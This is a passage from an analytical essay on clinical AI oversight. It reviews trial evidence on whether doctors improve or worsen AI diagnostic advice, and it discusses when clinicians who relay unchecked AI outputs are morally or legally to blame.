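However, in the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In more than 95% of the systems in the older analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Most rules about human oversight are written for this arrangement.

### The GPT-4 trial and its descendants

The best-known medical result comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomised 50 US doctors, 26 fully trained and 24 in training, to work through up to six written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Graders marked the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. Doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

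Doctors overruling a better system probably explains only part of the 16-point gap. The doctors could consult a chatbot as they liked, while the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt. A doctor who typed in a short question about one symptom never saw the answer that scored 92%, so she could not have overruled it. The trial shows that giving doctors access to a good system does not guarantee good results. It provides much less evidence about what happens when a doctor reviews a finished output, which is Dr Baker's situation.

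A second trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, is less discouraging. It randomised 92 doctors and asked them what to do for the patient in five cases, rather than what the diagnosis was. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than doctors without it and about as high as GPT-4 alone, so in this trial the doctors neither worsened the system's answers nor improved them much.

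Image reading has stronger evidence, from real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI. The software sorted the scans by risk, and most then went to one radiologist instead of two. This division of labour is close to the one that did well in the pooled experiments.

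But MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but not whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI. The same limit applies to the trials of polyp detection in colonoscopy.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They say language models already match or beat doctors at five tasks, from taking a history to managing chronic disease, and they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

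Their explanation, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), draws on research in which people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and experts do this most. This fits the break-even calculation, since someone who often overrides a good system will quickly exceed the 2.6% limit.

The essay moves from saying that AI outperforms doctors to saying that it does worse when paired with them. That step relies heavily on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, in which at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, but that review found that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone nor surpassed" the best performer. This is a weaker result than finding that doctors make the AI's results worse, because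 it is also consistent with doctors adding nothing. The difference matters because a doctor who adds nothing to diagnosis may still be useful for other reasons.

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated encounters and that a few recent studies still found doctors matching or beating AI. It also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. It sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This objection is reasonable, but as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out, newer models have also replaced the ones behind the essay's own strongest results, which include the GPT-4 trial.

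Two of the four authors also have a commercial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. These ties are a reason to look closely at which studies the authors left out, though they don't make the argument wrong.

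The evidence for the essay's first premise has grown since it appeared. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported results, published in Science, for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

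A gap that wide makes it hard for a clinician's check to improve on the system's advice. Suppose, generously, that a generalist could supply the right diagnosis in 36% of the hard cases that the system gets wrong. In 1,000 cases, she would correct 61 of its 170 errors. If she also overturned more than 61 of its 830 right answers, or 7.4%, her check would add more errors than it removed. Yet her own answer would be wrong in most of the cases, so she would have to defer to the system nearly every time they disagreed and choose the exceptions well.

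The comparison puts doctors at a disadvantage, however. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that real hospitals send such cases to specialists or a team, while the study used generalists. Microsoft also tested the system and the doctors separately, so the study provides no direct evidence of what happens when one reviews the other. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation cannot establish how patients would fare.

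Written cases also leave out some of the clinician's work, because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and described them. A doctor seeing a patient has to think of asking whether a mole has bled. A test that gives both her and the system the answer doesn't measure that skill. Some newer studies are closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model worked from the records of real emergency patients and matched or beat the doctors, though clinicians had written those records too.

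Better diagnoses may not lead to better health either. Sumant Ranji, a physician replying to the essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, cites a randomised trial of a language-model assistant in Kenyan primary care. The assistant improved what clinicians wrote down about diagnosis and treatment but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Ranji uses this result against the claim that AI alone would give better care. The objection applies equally to the claim that a doctor's check improves care, since almost none of the experiments in this dispute followed patients to see who got well.

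### When the advice is wrong

Averages over all cases don't show what a clinician does with the system's errors. To find out, experimenters usually plant some.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

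People usually cite this as proof that even experts follow bad advice, and it is. The same figures can also be used in the break-even sum. The most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 18% of the right ones. At the same rates, with a tool that was right in 950 of 1,000 cases, they would correct about 23 errors and introduce about 168. Their check would improve on the tool's advice only if the tool was right less than 72% of the time. For the least experienced group, the threshold is about 49%.

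The experiment doesn't fully support that calculation. The radiologists chose from several grades, and two good readers often differ by one grade, so some of the 168 "errors" would be differences of opinion about borderline scans. The radiologists might also have overruled the tool less often if they had known that it was right 95% of the time. Planted errors have this weakness in general, because a radiologist who sees a bad suggestion every few minutes may become wary, while one who sees a bad suggestion once a month may have stopped looking for them. In that case, the experiment understates how often radiologists would miss a bad suggestion in practice.

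Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Every doctor could see a language model's advice on six written cases. One group's advice was free of errors, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with error-free advice scored 85%, and the other group scored 73%.

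The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It shows only that bad advice is worse than good advice. Sánchez treats such findings as signals that need further testing, which seems about right. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did compare aided with unaided performance. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, correct advice greatly increased the chance of a right decision, and wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without advice.

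*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) has the most informative design. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be difficult. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it.

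The assistant also ran silently in consultations where the doctor could not see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes without its advice. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 56% of the time if the advice was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden. More than two-thirds of the matching errors made with visible advice would therefore probably have occurred anyway, so the 56% figure alone can't show how often the advice caused an error. The 17-point difference may be an effect of the advice, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

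The study has some limits. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which made the assistant seem more useful than it would in normal practice, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. But other experimenters could easily copy the hidden comparison.

Evidence from working clinics is scarce. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before the consultation, a chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses, and the specialist spent about 15 seconds reading it. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes whether the specialist had received a report, and did little better than guessing. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply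 adopt the chatbot's content.

The test's result is reassuring up to a point. When the chatbot and the specialist both recorded a diagnosis, they rarely disagreed. If the chatbot mostly suggests what a specialist would have written anyway, copying it usually wouldn't change the diagnosis, and the test would miss it. The test would detect doctors following unusual advice, but the chatbot may have given little of it.

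### Whether explanations help

Developers have put a great deal of work into explanations that should help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones, but the results are mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But a tool can produce that gain by leading people to accept good advice more often, without making them any better at spotting bad advice.

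In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone. The bare diagnosis and the list gave smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

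Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, and those who saw a bare diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage probably came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare answer. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

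The ranked list did worst. When its first answer was wrong, radiologists who saw it accepted that answer 63% of the time if the accompanying reasons were sound and 80% of the time if they were not. This is surprising because doctors learn to make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives. But these percentages come from only about seven wrong cases, so a few misleading images could account for much of the effect.

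*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and suggests that feedback may help. When participants found out afterwards whether they had been right, explanations from the AI were associated with the person and AI together outperforming either alone, but without feedback they were associated with joint performance that fell short of this. The reanalysis compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people need to see which explanations turned out to be wrong before they can learn to recognise a bad one.

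Clinicians who send patients home on a "benign" result mostly get no feedback, like participants in the studies that gave none. Radiologists whose patients go on to biopsy get more, because the biopsy can show whether their reading was right. If the reanalysis is right, a hospital might gain more from telling clinicians how their past overrides turned out than from buying a tool with longer explanations.

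### Judging before seeing the output

Dr Baker examined the mole before she read the tool's answer, as clinicians are usually advised to do. There is little direct evidence that this order improves accuracy.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a trial with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them. In one arrangement, clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and in the other they gave theirs first. In both, the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave theirs first scored 82%, and those with ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. The differences between the two arrangements, and between each of them and the AI alone, were small enough to be due to chance.

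Judging first did not help on average and, if anything, made results slightly worse. But an average is a poor test of this safeguard. When most of the advice is right, people who see it early will get most cases right. Seeing it early is dangerous in the few cases where the advice is wrong, and 70 clinicians working on a handful of cases cannot show much about those. The re-arrest experiment described earlier also gave a mixed result.

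Having a clinician write down her view first may also let her clinic count how often she was right when she and the tool disagreed, which is the figure needed for the break-even sum. The clinic could estimate this from a random sample of patients, so it would not have to ask for a first opinion on every one.

Some teachers also want doctors to reason first to help them learn. Liu and colleagues describe a method of supervision in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. This gives trainees practice even if it makes no difference to the current patient.

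### Whether regular use erodes skill

A clinician's ability to catch errors may depend on how much she has used the system. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres began using AI to spot growths and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

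This drop is large and happened within months, but the study didn't randomise the doctors. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier period, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez calls the result a signal and says it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Later writers have cited the study more than they have added to it. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, presents it as the clearest real-world demonstration of the problem and uses it to warn psychologists against depending on AI. Emanuel and colleagues cite loss of skill as a reason to expect AI's lead over doctors to grow, and so to leave doctors out. One before-and-after comparison of colonoscopies is too little evidence for either conclusion.

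If the software is always on, patients may still gain more from it than they lose through their doctor's declining skill. In an earlier randomised trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez reports, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill matters when the software is off or when it fails, and the doctor's check is meant to catch those failures. If a clinician who caught half of a system's errors became worse at catching them by the same proportion as the detection rate fell in Poland, she would catch 39%. With a system that is 95% accurate, her check would then improve on the system's advice only if she overturned less than 2.1% of its right outputs, down from 2.6%.

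Trainees may be worse off than experienced doctors, since they could never acquire the skill. Liu and colleagues call this "never-skilling". In their example, a student lets a language model list the causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. The worry is reasonable but hard to test, because researchers would have to follow students for years while the tools keep changing.

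Clinics could add to the problem by giving routine cases to AI. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that clinicians would then see only the hardest cases while losing the practice that prepared them for those. A dermatologist who sees only lesions a tool has marked as suspicious would gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary harmless mole looks like. A clinic could guard against this by having its doctors read some ordinary cases without the tool. But if the tool is better than the doctors, some of those patients would get a worse answer unless the clinic also ran the tool afterwards.

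## When a clinician who passes on AI advice is morally to blame

Suppose Dr Adams overrules right outputs as readily as wrong ones, so his patient lost nothing when he didn't look at the mole. He might still deserve blame, since he didn't know this and made no effort to find out. Conversely, a clinician can deprive a patient of a useful check but have a good excuse. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) distinguishes saying that an act was wrong from saying that the person is responsible for it, and calls this the crucial distinction in this area.

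### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), this knowledge may include what she is doing, its possible consequences, what makes it wrong and what she could do instead.

Dr Adams normally meets the control condition. Nobody stopped him from looking at the mole, and looking takes seconds. He couldn't control whether the tool made a mistake, but the complaint against him is that he didn't look.

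The knowledge requirement for blame is less straightforward. The clinician knows that he is passing on a result he hasn't checked, and that he could check it, but he doesn't know that it is wrong. Some philosophers think a person is to blame for a harm only if he foresaw that specific harm, while others think foreseeing harm of that general kind is enough. The second view suits medicine better. A surgeon who doesn't wash his hands can't say which patient will get an infection, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

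### Recklessness and negligence

Someone is reckless if he knows that he is running a risk, and negligent if he fails to take reasonable care without noticing the risk. Dr Adams is reckless if he thinks, "These tools miss some melanomas, and I have no idea how many this one misses," but relays the result anyway because he wants to go to lunch, and negligent if he relays it without the thought occurring to him. (The section "What the law expects of a clinician who follows AI advice" covers the legal meaning of negligence.)

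Blaming him for negligence is harder to justify, because he wasn't aware of doing anything wrong. Trofimov (2022), in *Negligence is not ignorance*, discusses Rosen's case of a surgeon who gives a patient the wrong type of blood. The correct type is in the patient's record, but it doesn't occur to the surgeon to look. Trofimov argues that she isn't ignorant in the sense that excuses people, because she knows that surgeons must check blood types and fails to bring it to mind. We can fairly expect people to use knowledge they can reasonably call up, but not knowledge they don't have.

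Dr Adams resembles the surgeon if he knows that software makes mistakes and that nobody has told him how this tool performed in tests, because he only had to remember what he already knew. But if he is the trainee whose supervisor told him that results go straight to patients, he falsely believes that someone competent has approved the practice, and remembering what he knows would not correct that belief.

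After 200 correct results, a doctor is less likely to consider that the system might be wrong. But doctors can foresee this. One physician interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore." The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless hold that a person who knowingly risks forgetting something important can be responsible for the later lapse. On their view, a doctor who expects to stop checking and does nothing to prevent it can be to blame, even if he doesn't think of the danger on the day.

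### When ignorance is itself a fault

Mishra imagines a doctor who uses a classifier for childhood illnesses on older patients, unaware that they are outside its scope. Whether this excuses him depends on why he is unaware. In Mishra's comparison, a doctor who can't treat a disease is to blame if he paid no attention when his medical school taught the treatment, but not if nobody has discovered one.

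The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what he later does is wrong. A user of clinical AI might skip the training session, click past the page that lists which patients the tool is unsuitable for, or never ask who tested it.

A clinician's earlier lapse makes them blameworthy for passing on bad advice only if it explains why they didn't know the advice was unreliable. If Dr Adams skipped the training but the trainer didn't know about the tool's weakness either, attending would not have helped. He was wrong to skip it, but that doesn't make him blameworthy for the missed melanoma. For the same reason, users have a partial excuse when a tool fails on a group of patients and the developer never measured how it performs on that group.

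Mishra also thinks people deserve less blame for ignorance that would have been hard to correct. Working out how far to rely on a classifier takes skills that most doctors lack, so a doctor who misjudges this without help is less at fault than one who gets a purely medical question wrong. A doctor who has been taught how to do it and ignores the lesson no longer has that excuse.

### Whether blame needs a knowing lapse

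Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that tracing ignorance back to an earlier failure leads to a surprising conclusion. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out Rosen's version in detail before criticising it. Applied to Dr Adams, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Dr Adams sends home a patient with melanoma without realising that he should have looked. He is to blame only if his ignorance is his own fault.
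2. His ignorance is his own fault only if it came from an earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as not reading the tool's instructions.
3. He is to blame for not reading them only if he knew at the time that he should. If he didn't know, we have to ask whether that ignorance was his fault, and so on.

The questions stop only at a moment when he did something he knew he shouldn't do, all things considered. Philosophers call this akrasia. If there was no such moment, he is not to blame for anything that followed. Rosen adds that we can never be confident that someone acted this way, so we should suspend judgement about blame. The argument also applies to moral ignorance. A doctor who sincerely believed that relaying unchecked results was good practice would have the same excuse as one who misread a label.

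This view is attractive because it seems unfair to blame people for not doing what they didn't know they should do. But it would excuse the surgeon unless she had knowingly neglected some precaution earlier, and it would most easily excuse the most complacent clinicians.

FitzPatrick replies that he doubts it is so hard to identify cases where people act against their own better judgment. When he eats a heaping bowl of ice cream, he knows perfectly well that it's a bad idea because of his cholesterol. Similar cases are common in clinics. For example, a doctor who ticks "I have read the instructions" without reading them probably knows that he shouldn't.

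He also thinks that, even without a knowing lapse, ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to learn better but failed to because of a vice such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. Neil Levy objects that someone who doesn't regard his incuriosity as a vice has no reason, given his own values, to do anything about it. This objection has some force for a person who grew up with bad values and never met any others, but less for doctors, whose training repeatedly gives them reasons to find out what their instruments can't do.

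Other critics reject different parts of the strict view. Alexander Guerrero thinks someone can be to blame for doing what he recognises may well be wrong, even if he isn't sure. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that the strict view uses too narrow an idea of control, and builds an alternative on people's capacities. On that kind of account, it matters whether Dr Adams was able to notice the risk as well as whether he did. The main rival Wieland (2020) describes in *Ethics of ignorance* is the view that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. On this view, Dr Adams is to blame if he never asked about testing because he didn't much care what happened to patients, but he may not be if it was because he had been awake for 30 hours.

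The critics seem right, at least about professionals. A patient depends on her doctor to think of dangers she can't be expected to foresee, so a doctor who says "it didn't occur to me" is admitting that he failed to do part of his job.

### What the user of an opaque system has to know

Even if doctors have a duty to inform themselves, it's unclear how much they need to know about a system that nobody can see inside. Mishra thinks doctors need to know how the system's accuracy compares with their own and what to do when they disagree with it. How to handle such disagreements is a question for philosophers as much as for doctors.

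A doctor disagrees with a diagnostic classifier that is about as reliable as he is. Without much thought, he assumes that he should stick to his own judgement in such cases. He treats the patient accordingly and causes an injury that following the classifier would have prevented.

The case for blaming the doctor is that he formed his belief hastily, without the reasoning an expert would use. Mishra compares him to a layperson who thumps a coughing stranger on the back and makes things worse. Even if some doctors would have done the same, the layperson had no good grounds for it. But some philosophers who specialise in disagreement also think that one may keep one's view when an equal disagrees, and they defend this partly by saying it seems intuitively right. The doctor relied on the same intuition, so it is hard to see why he is to blame for holding the belief when they are not.

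Mishra leaves the puzzle open but offers three possible answers. The doctor may still be to blame, because he skipped the counterarguments that the experts considered. He may not be ignorant, since he used the same evidence as they did. Or it may be a mistake to judge him by whether he reasoned as an expert would. The last answer looks the most promising. A doctor doesn't need a theory of disagreement to see that two good sources have given conflicting answers about a sick patient, and that this is a reason to repeat a test or ask someone. If he had time to do that and didn't, he is to blame for ignoring the conflict, whichever theory he held.

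The same reasoning applies to Dr Chen. Her mistake in trusting the tool's overall record is largely excusable, since few doctors learn why that record is a poor guide to disagreements like hers. But she could have weighed the harm of a missed melanoma against that of a needless biopsy without knowing anything about the tool.

### When Dr Adams is right by luck

Dr Adams acts the same way whether the mole is harmless or a melanoma. He might get a telling-off if it is harmless and anyone finds out, but people will be outraged if it is a melanoma. Philosophers speak of moral luck when we can correctly judge a person for something that depends largely on factors beyond her control.

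Zimmerman denies that results matter in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he holds that the consequences of an act, even foreseen ones, add nothing to the blame a person deserves for deciding to do wrong. He and Ishtiyaque Haji also think that people can be to blame for a right act if they believed it was wrong when they did it.

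Dr Adams seems equally to blame in both versions, since he took the same amount of care in each. But he has more to answer for when the patient has melanoma. He owes her an explanation and an apology, and it would be strange if he felt no worse about her than about the others.

The patient with the harmless mole may also have grounds for complaint. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports focus groups in which many participants wanted the physician to verify the AI's output with an independent assessment. If Dr Adams's patient expected the same, he let her down even though the result was correct.

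Luck also affected how much risk he exposed his patient to. The risk was small if his clinic happened to buy an excellent tool and large if it bought a poor one. He didn't know which it had bought, so his blame should depend on what he could reasonably have guessed about the tool's quality, not on its actual quality. A tool that a hospital has bought has probably passed some tests, so relaying its output is less reckless than relaying the output of a free app.

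### Developers, hospitals and the clinician in the middle

Companies often sell clinical AI as advice and leave the final decision to the clinician. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue that this makes the clinician a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system that other people built. They hold that a person is responsible for a result if she acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers meet both conditions, because nobody forces them to sell to hospitals, and they can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes accept the mistake.

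Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. In its training data, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often, because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. The model therefore predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. No hospital used it, but a clinician who accepted its prediction uncritically could have sent home a patient who needed critical care. Smith and colleagues would hold the clinician and the developer jointly responsible.

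Smith and colleagues don't think a developer can escape responsibility by warning users to double-check. Clinicians would then have to catch the mistakes of a system that is supposed to see things they can't, and they would be at fault whether they followed a wrong output or rejected a right one. This describes Dr Chen's position well, but it excuses Dr Adams much less, because he never had a view of his own to weigh against the tool's. Smith and colleagues themselves think it is fair to blame a clinician for a reckless decision.

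Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, object to systems that leave clinicians only to accept or replace a recommendation. A clinician in this role absorbs liability for a process in which she had little part, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. If a system recommends insulin, for instance, she may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Lawton and colleagues compare her to the drivers in many Tesla crashes in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

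Their moral argument, which is separate from the legal one, rests on the control condition. A clinician who had no realistic chance of catching an error isn't to blame for missing it, though she may still blame herself. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. They think that AI could make this worse, because people may be unable to find out why the system failed and learn from it. They would prefer systems that predict the effects of each treatment and leave the doctor and patient to choose. In the paper's competing interests, Lawton lists himself as "a potential liability sink"; he heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals.

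Shefali Patil and two co-authors made a related complaint in JAMA Health Forum in March 2025. They called the burden on physicians "immense, almost superhuman" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Doctors have to judge when to follow the AI and when to override it, often without knowing how it reached its answer. Christopher Myers, one of the co-authors, compares this to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it (McCombs School of Business, *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, 2025). The three want hospitals to provide checklists, track patient outcomes and let doctors practise with AI in simulations.

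The break-even calculation supports them, because it shows that a doctor who checks an accurate tool has very little room for mistaken overrides. It would be unfair to blame her for making a few too many. But Dr Adams never attempted anything so difficult. Looking at a mole and asking whether anyone has tested the tool are both within a doctor's ordinary abilities.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, start from a case much like Dr Chen's. A radiologist thinks a tumour may be malignant, but an AI with a better record classifies it as benign. He has disagreed with its results before and been wrong, so he defers and recommends no biopsy. The patient dies of the cancer. Lang and colleagues think some of the responsibility for such a death may belong to nobody, which they call a responsibility gap. We normally expect a doctor to anticipate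 errors, explain the diagnosis, answer for any harm and prevent a repetition. He may be unable to do these things when nobody can tell how the system reaches its results, and they hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

They propose that people volunteer to fill the gap. Hospitals and their staff would explain outputs to patients and answer for harm, while developers would anticipate errors and correct them. This division of work is sensible and addresses their worry that one unlucky person might otherwise bear the whole burden. The proposal is less convincing as an account of blame. They hold that refusing to volunteer would be wrong but blameless, which is odd when the refuser is a company that sold the tool knowing it would sometimes fail. The gap in their example also looks smaller than they suggest, because the radiologist could have recommended a biopsy just in case.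 They answer that he shouldn't bear all the blame for a decision he reached with an AI, which may be true, but he would still bear some of it.

People who share responsibility for a harm can each be fully to blame for it, whereas a developer and a hospital that share the cost of compensation each pay less. If a developer hid a flaw and Dr Adams passed on the result without checking it, both could be fully to blame. The developer's fault lessens Dr Adams's blame only if it affected what he could do or know.

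Clinicians have some defence if they had good reason to trust other people's work. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, propose a "principle of confidence", which already applies to activities such as driving and surgery. Under this principle, each person may assume that the others are taking due care, without repeatedly checking, unless there are concrete signs otherwise. A doctor would lose this protection if she used a tool outside its authorised purpose or had serious doubts about its reliability.

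Verdicchio and Perin see two problems with applying this principle to AI. It may be too early to assume that some systems are normally reliable, and a doctor who never examines the outputs is unlikely to notice signs of error that should make her stop trusting the system. They also oppose full automation in medicine, so they probably wouldn't extend the principle to Dr Diaz. But it fits him well if his clinic is watching for those signs on his behalf.

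### Overwork and pressure from employers

A clinician may know that he should check a system's advice but not have time. AHRQ points out that hospitals often bring in AI to save effort, which gives clinicians a reason to review its outputs less carefully. Smith and colleagues describe how other pressures can build up when an official body recommends a system, the hospital buys it and expects staff to use it, the doctor's insurer expects the same, and the patient asks for it.

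Verdicchio and Perin mention a principle from the philosophy of law that excuses people who break a rule because exceptional pressure left them unable to comply. It might excuse a doctor who is covering for two absent colleagues on a winter night. It is less clear that it excuses a doctor whose clinic is that short-staffed every day, because he has had months to do something about the pressure, even if it feels the same to him.

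Suppose that Dr Adams relays 60 results a day, and that looking at each mole and asking one question takes half a minute. Checking them all would take half an hour. He has no case for skipping the checks if they would only make him late for lunch, but he has a good one if they would take that half hour from two patients who urgently need him. In that situation, the managers who set his schedule are to blame.

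A common reply to the excuse of workload is that a professional may refuse to work unsafely, or report the problem. Smith and colleagues note that professional standards may require a doctor to reject an AI system. Refusing can harm a doctor's career, especially if he is a trainee who needs a good reference, and the clinic may simply give the work to someone else. Reporting the problem is usually less risky. Workload is therefore a fairly strong excuse in a doctor's first week, but a much weaker one after a year if he has told nobody.

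Workload also excuses some faults better than others. A doctor with no time to look at the mole still has time to say that he hasn't looked, so being busy is a poor excuse for letting the patient think that he has.

A system's design can also put pressure on clinicians. An interviewee in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) says that disagreeing with a fluent, reasonable-sounding system takes considerable mental effort on a busy shift. He doesn't fault physicians for this and thinks the system should make its uncertainty visible. This is a fair defence of a doctor who followed a chatbot's polished argument, but it hardly applies to Dr Adams, because the screen showed only one word and no argument.

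### Verdicts on the four clinicians

Dr Adams is equally to blame whether the mole is harmless or a melanoma. This assumes that a doctor can be to blame for not thinking of a danger that his training equipped him to think of. On Rosen and Zimmerman's view, he is to blame only if he knowingly did wrong at some point. If he is the trainee who was following his supervisor's instructions, the supervisor bears most of the blame.

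Dr Baker is not to blame, even if she missed a melanoma. This assumes that blame depends on the care a person takes, not on whether she succeeds. Dr Baker would lose this defence if she knew she had become bad at recognising melanomas and still examined patients without help.

Dr Chen is the hardest to judge, because she alone suspected cancer. The strict view excuses her, since she believed she was doing what was best for the patient. On Guerrero's view she is more open to blame, because she knew of a serious risk and went ahead. She deserves little blame for believing the tool, but some for deciding what to do on that belief alone and for not telling the patient about her suspicion. This assumes a doctor's duty to weigh the harm of a missed cancer doesn't depend on how well she understands the software.

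Dr Diaz is not to blame for leaving the mole unexamined, provided he has good reason to think that the validation was sound and covers this patient, and that someone is watching for errors. This assumes that a professional may rely on colleagues' work without repeating it. He would be to blame if the patient told him that the mole had bled last week and he read out "benign" anyway.

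## What the law expects of a clinician who follows AI advice

Dr Adams may be equally to blame whether the mole is harmless or a melanoma, but only the patient with melanoma could successfully sue him. A patient who claims negligence has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach harmed her. That standard is the care a reasonably competent clinician would have given. The patient with the harmless mole suffered no injury, so her claim would fail however careless he was.

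Courts are also less forgiving of personal excuses than moral philosophers are. They compare a doctor with an ordinarily skilled doctor in the same field, and inexperience generally doesn't lower the standard. A trainee who relayed results because his supervisor told him to might have a good moral excuse and still have been negligent.

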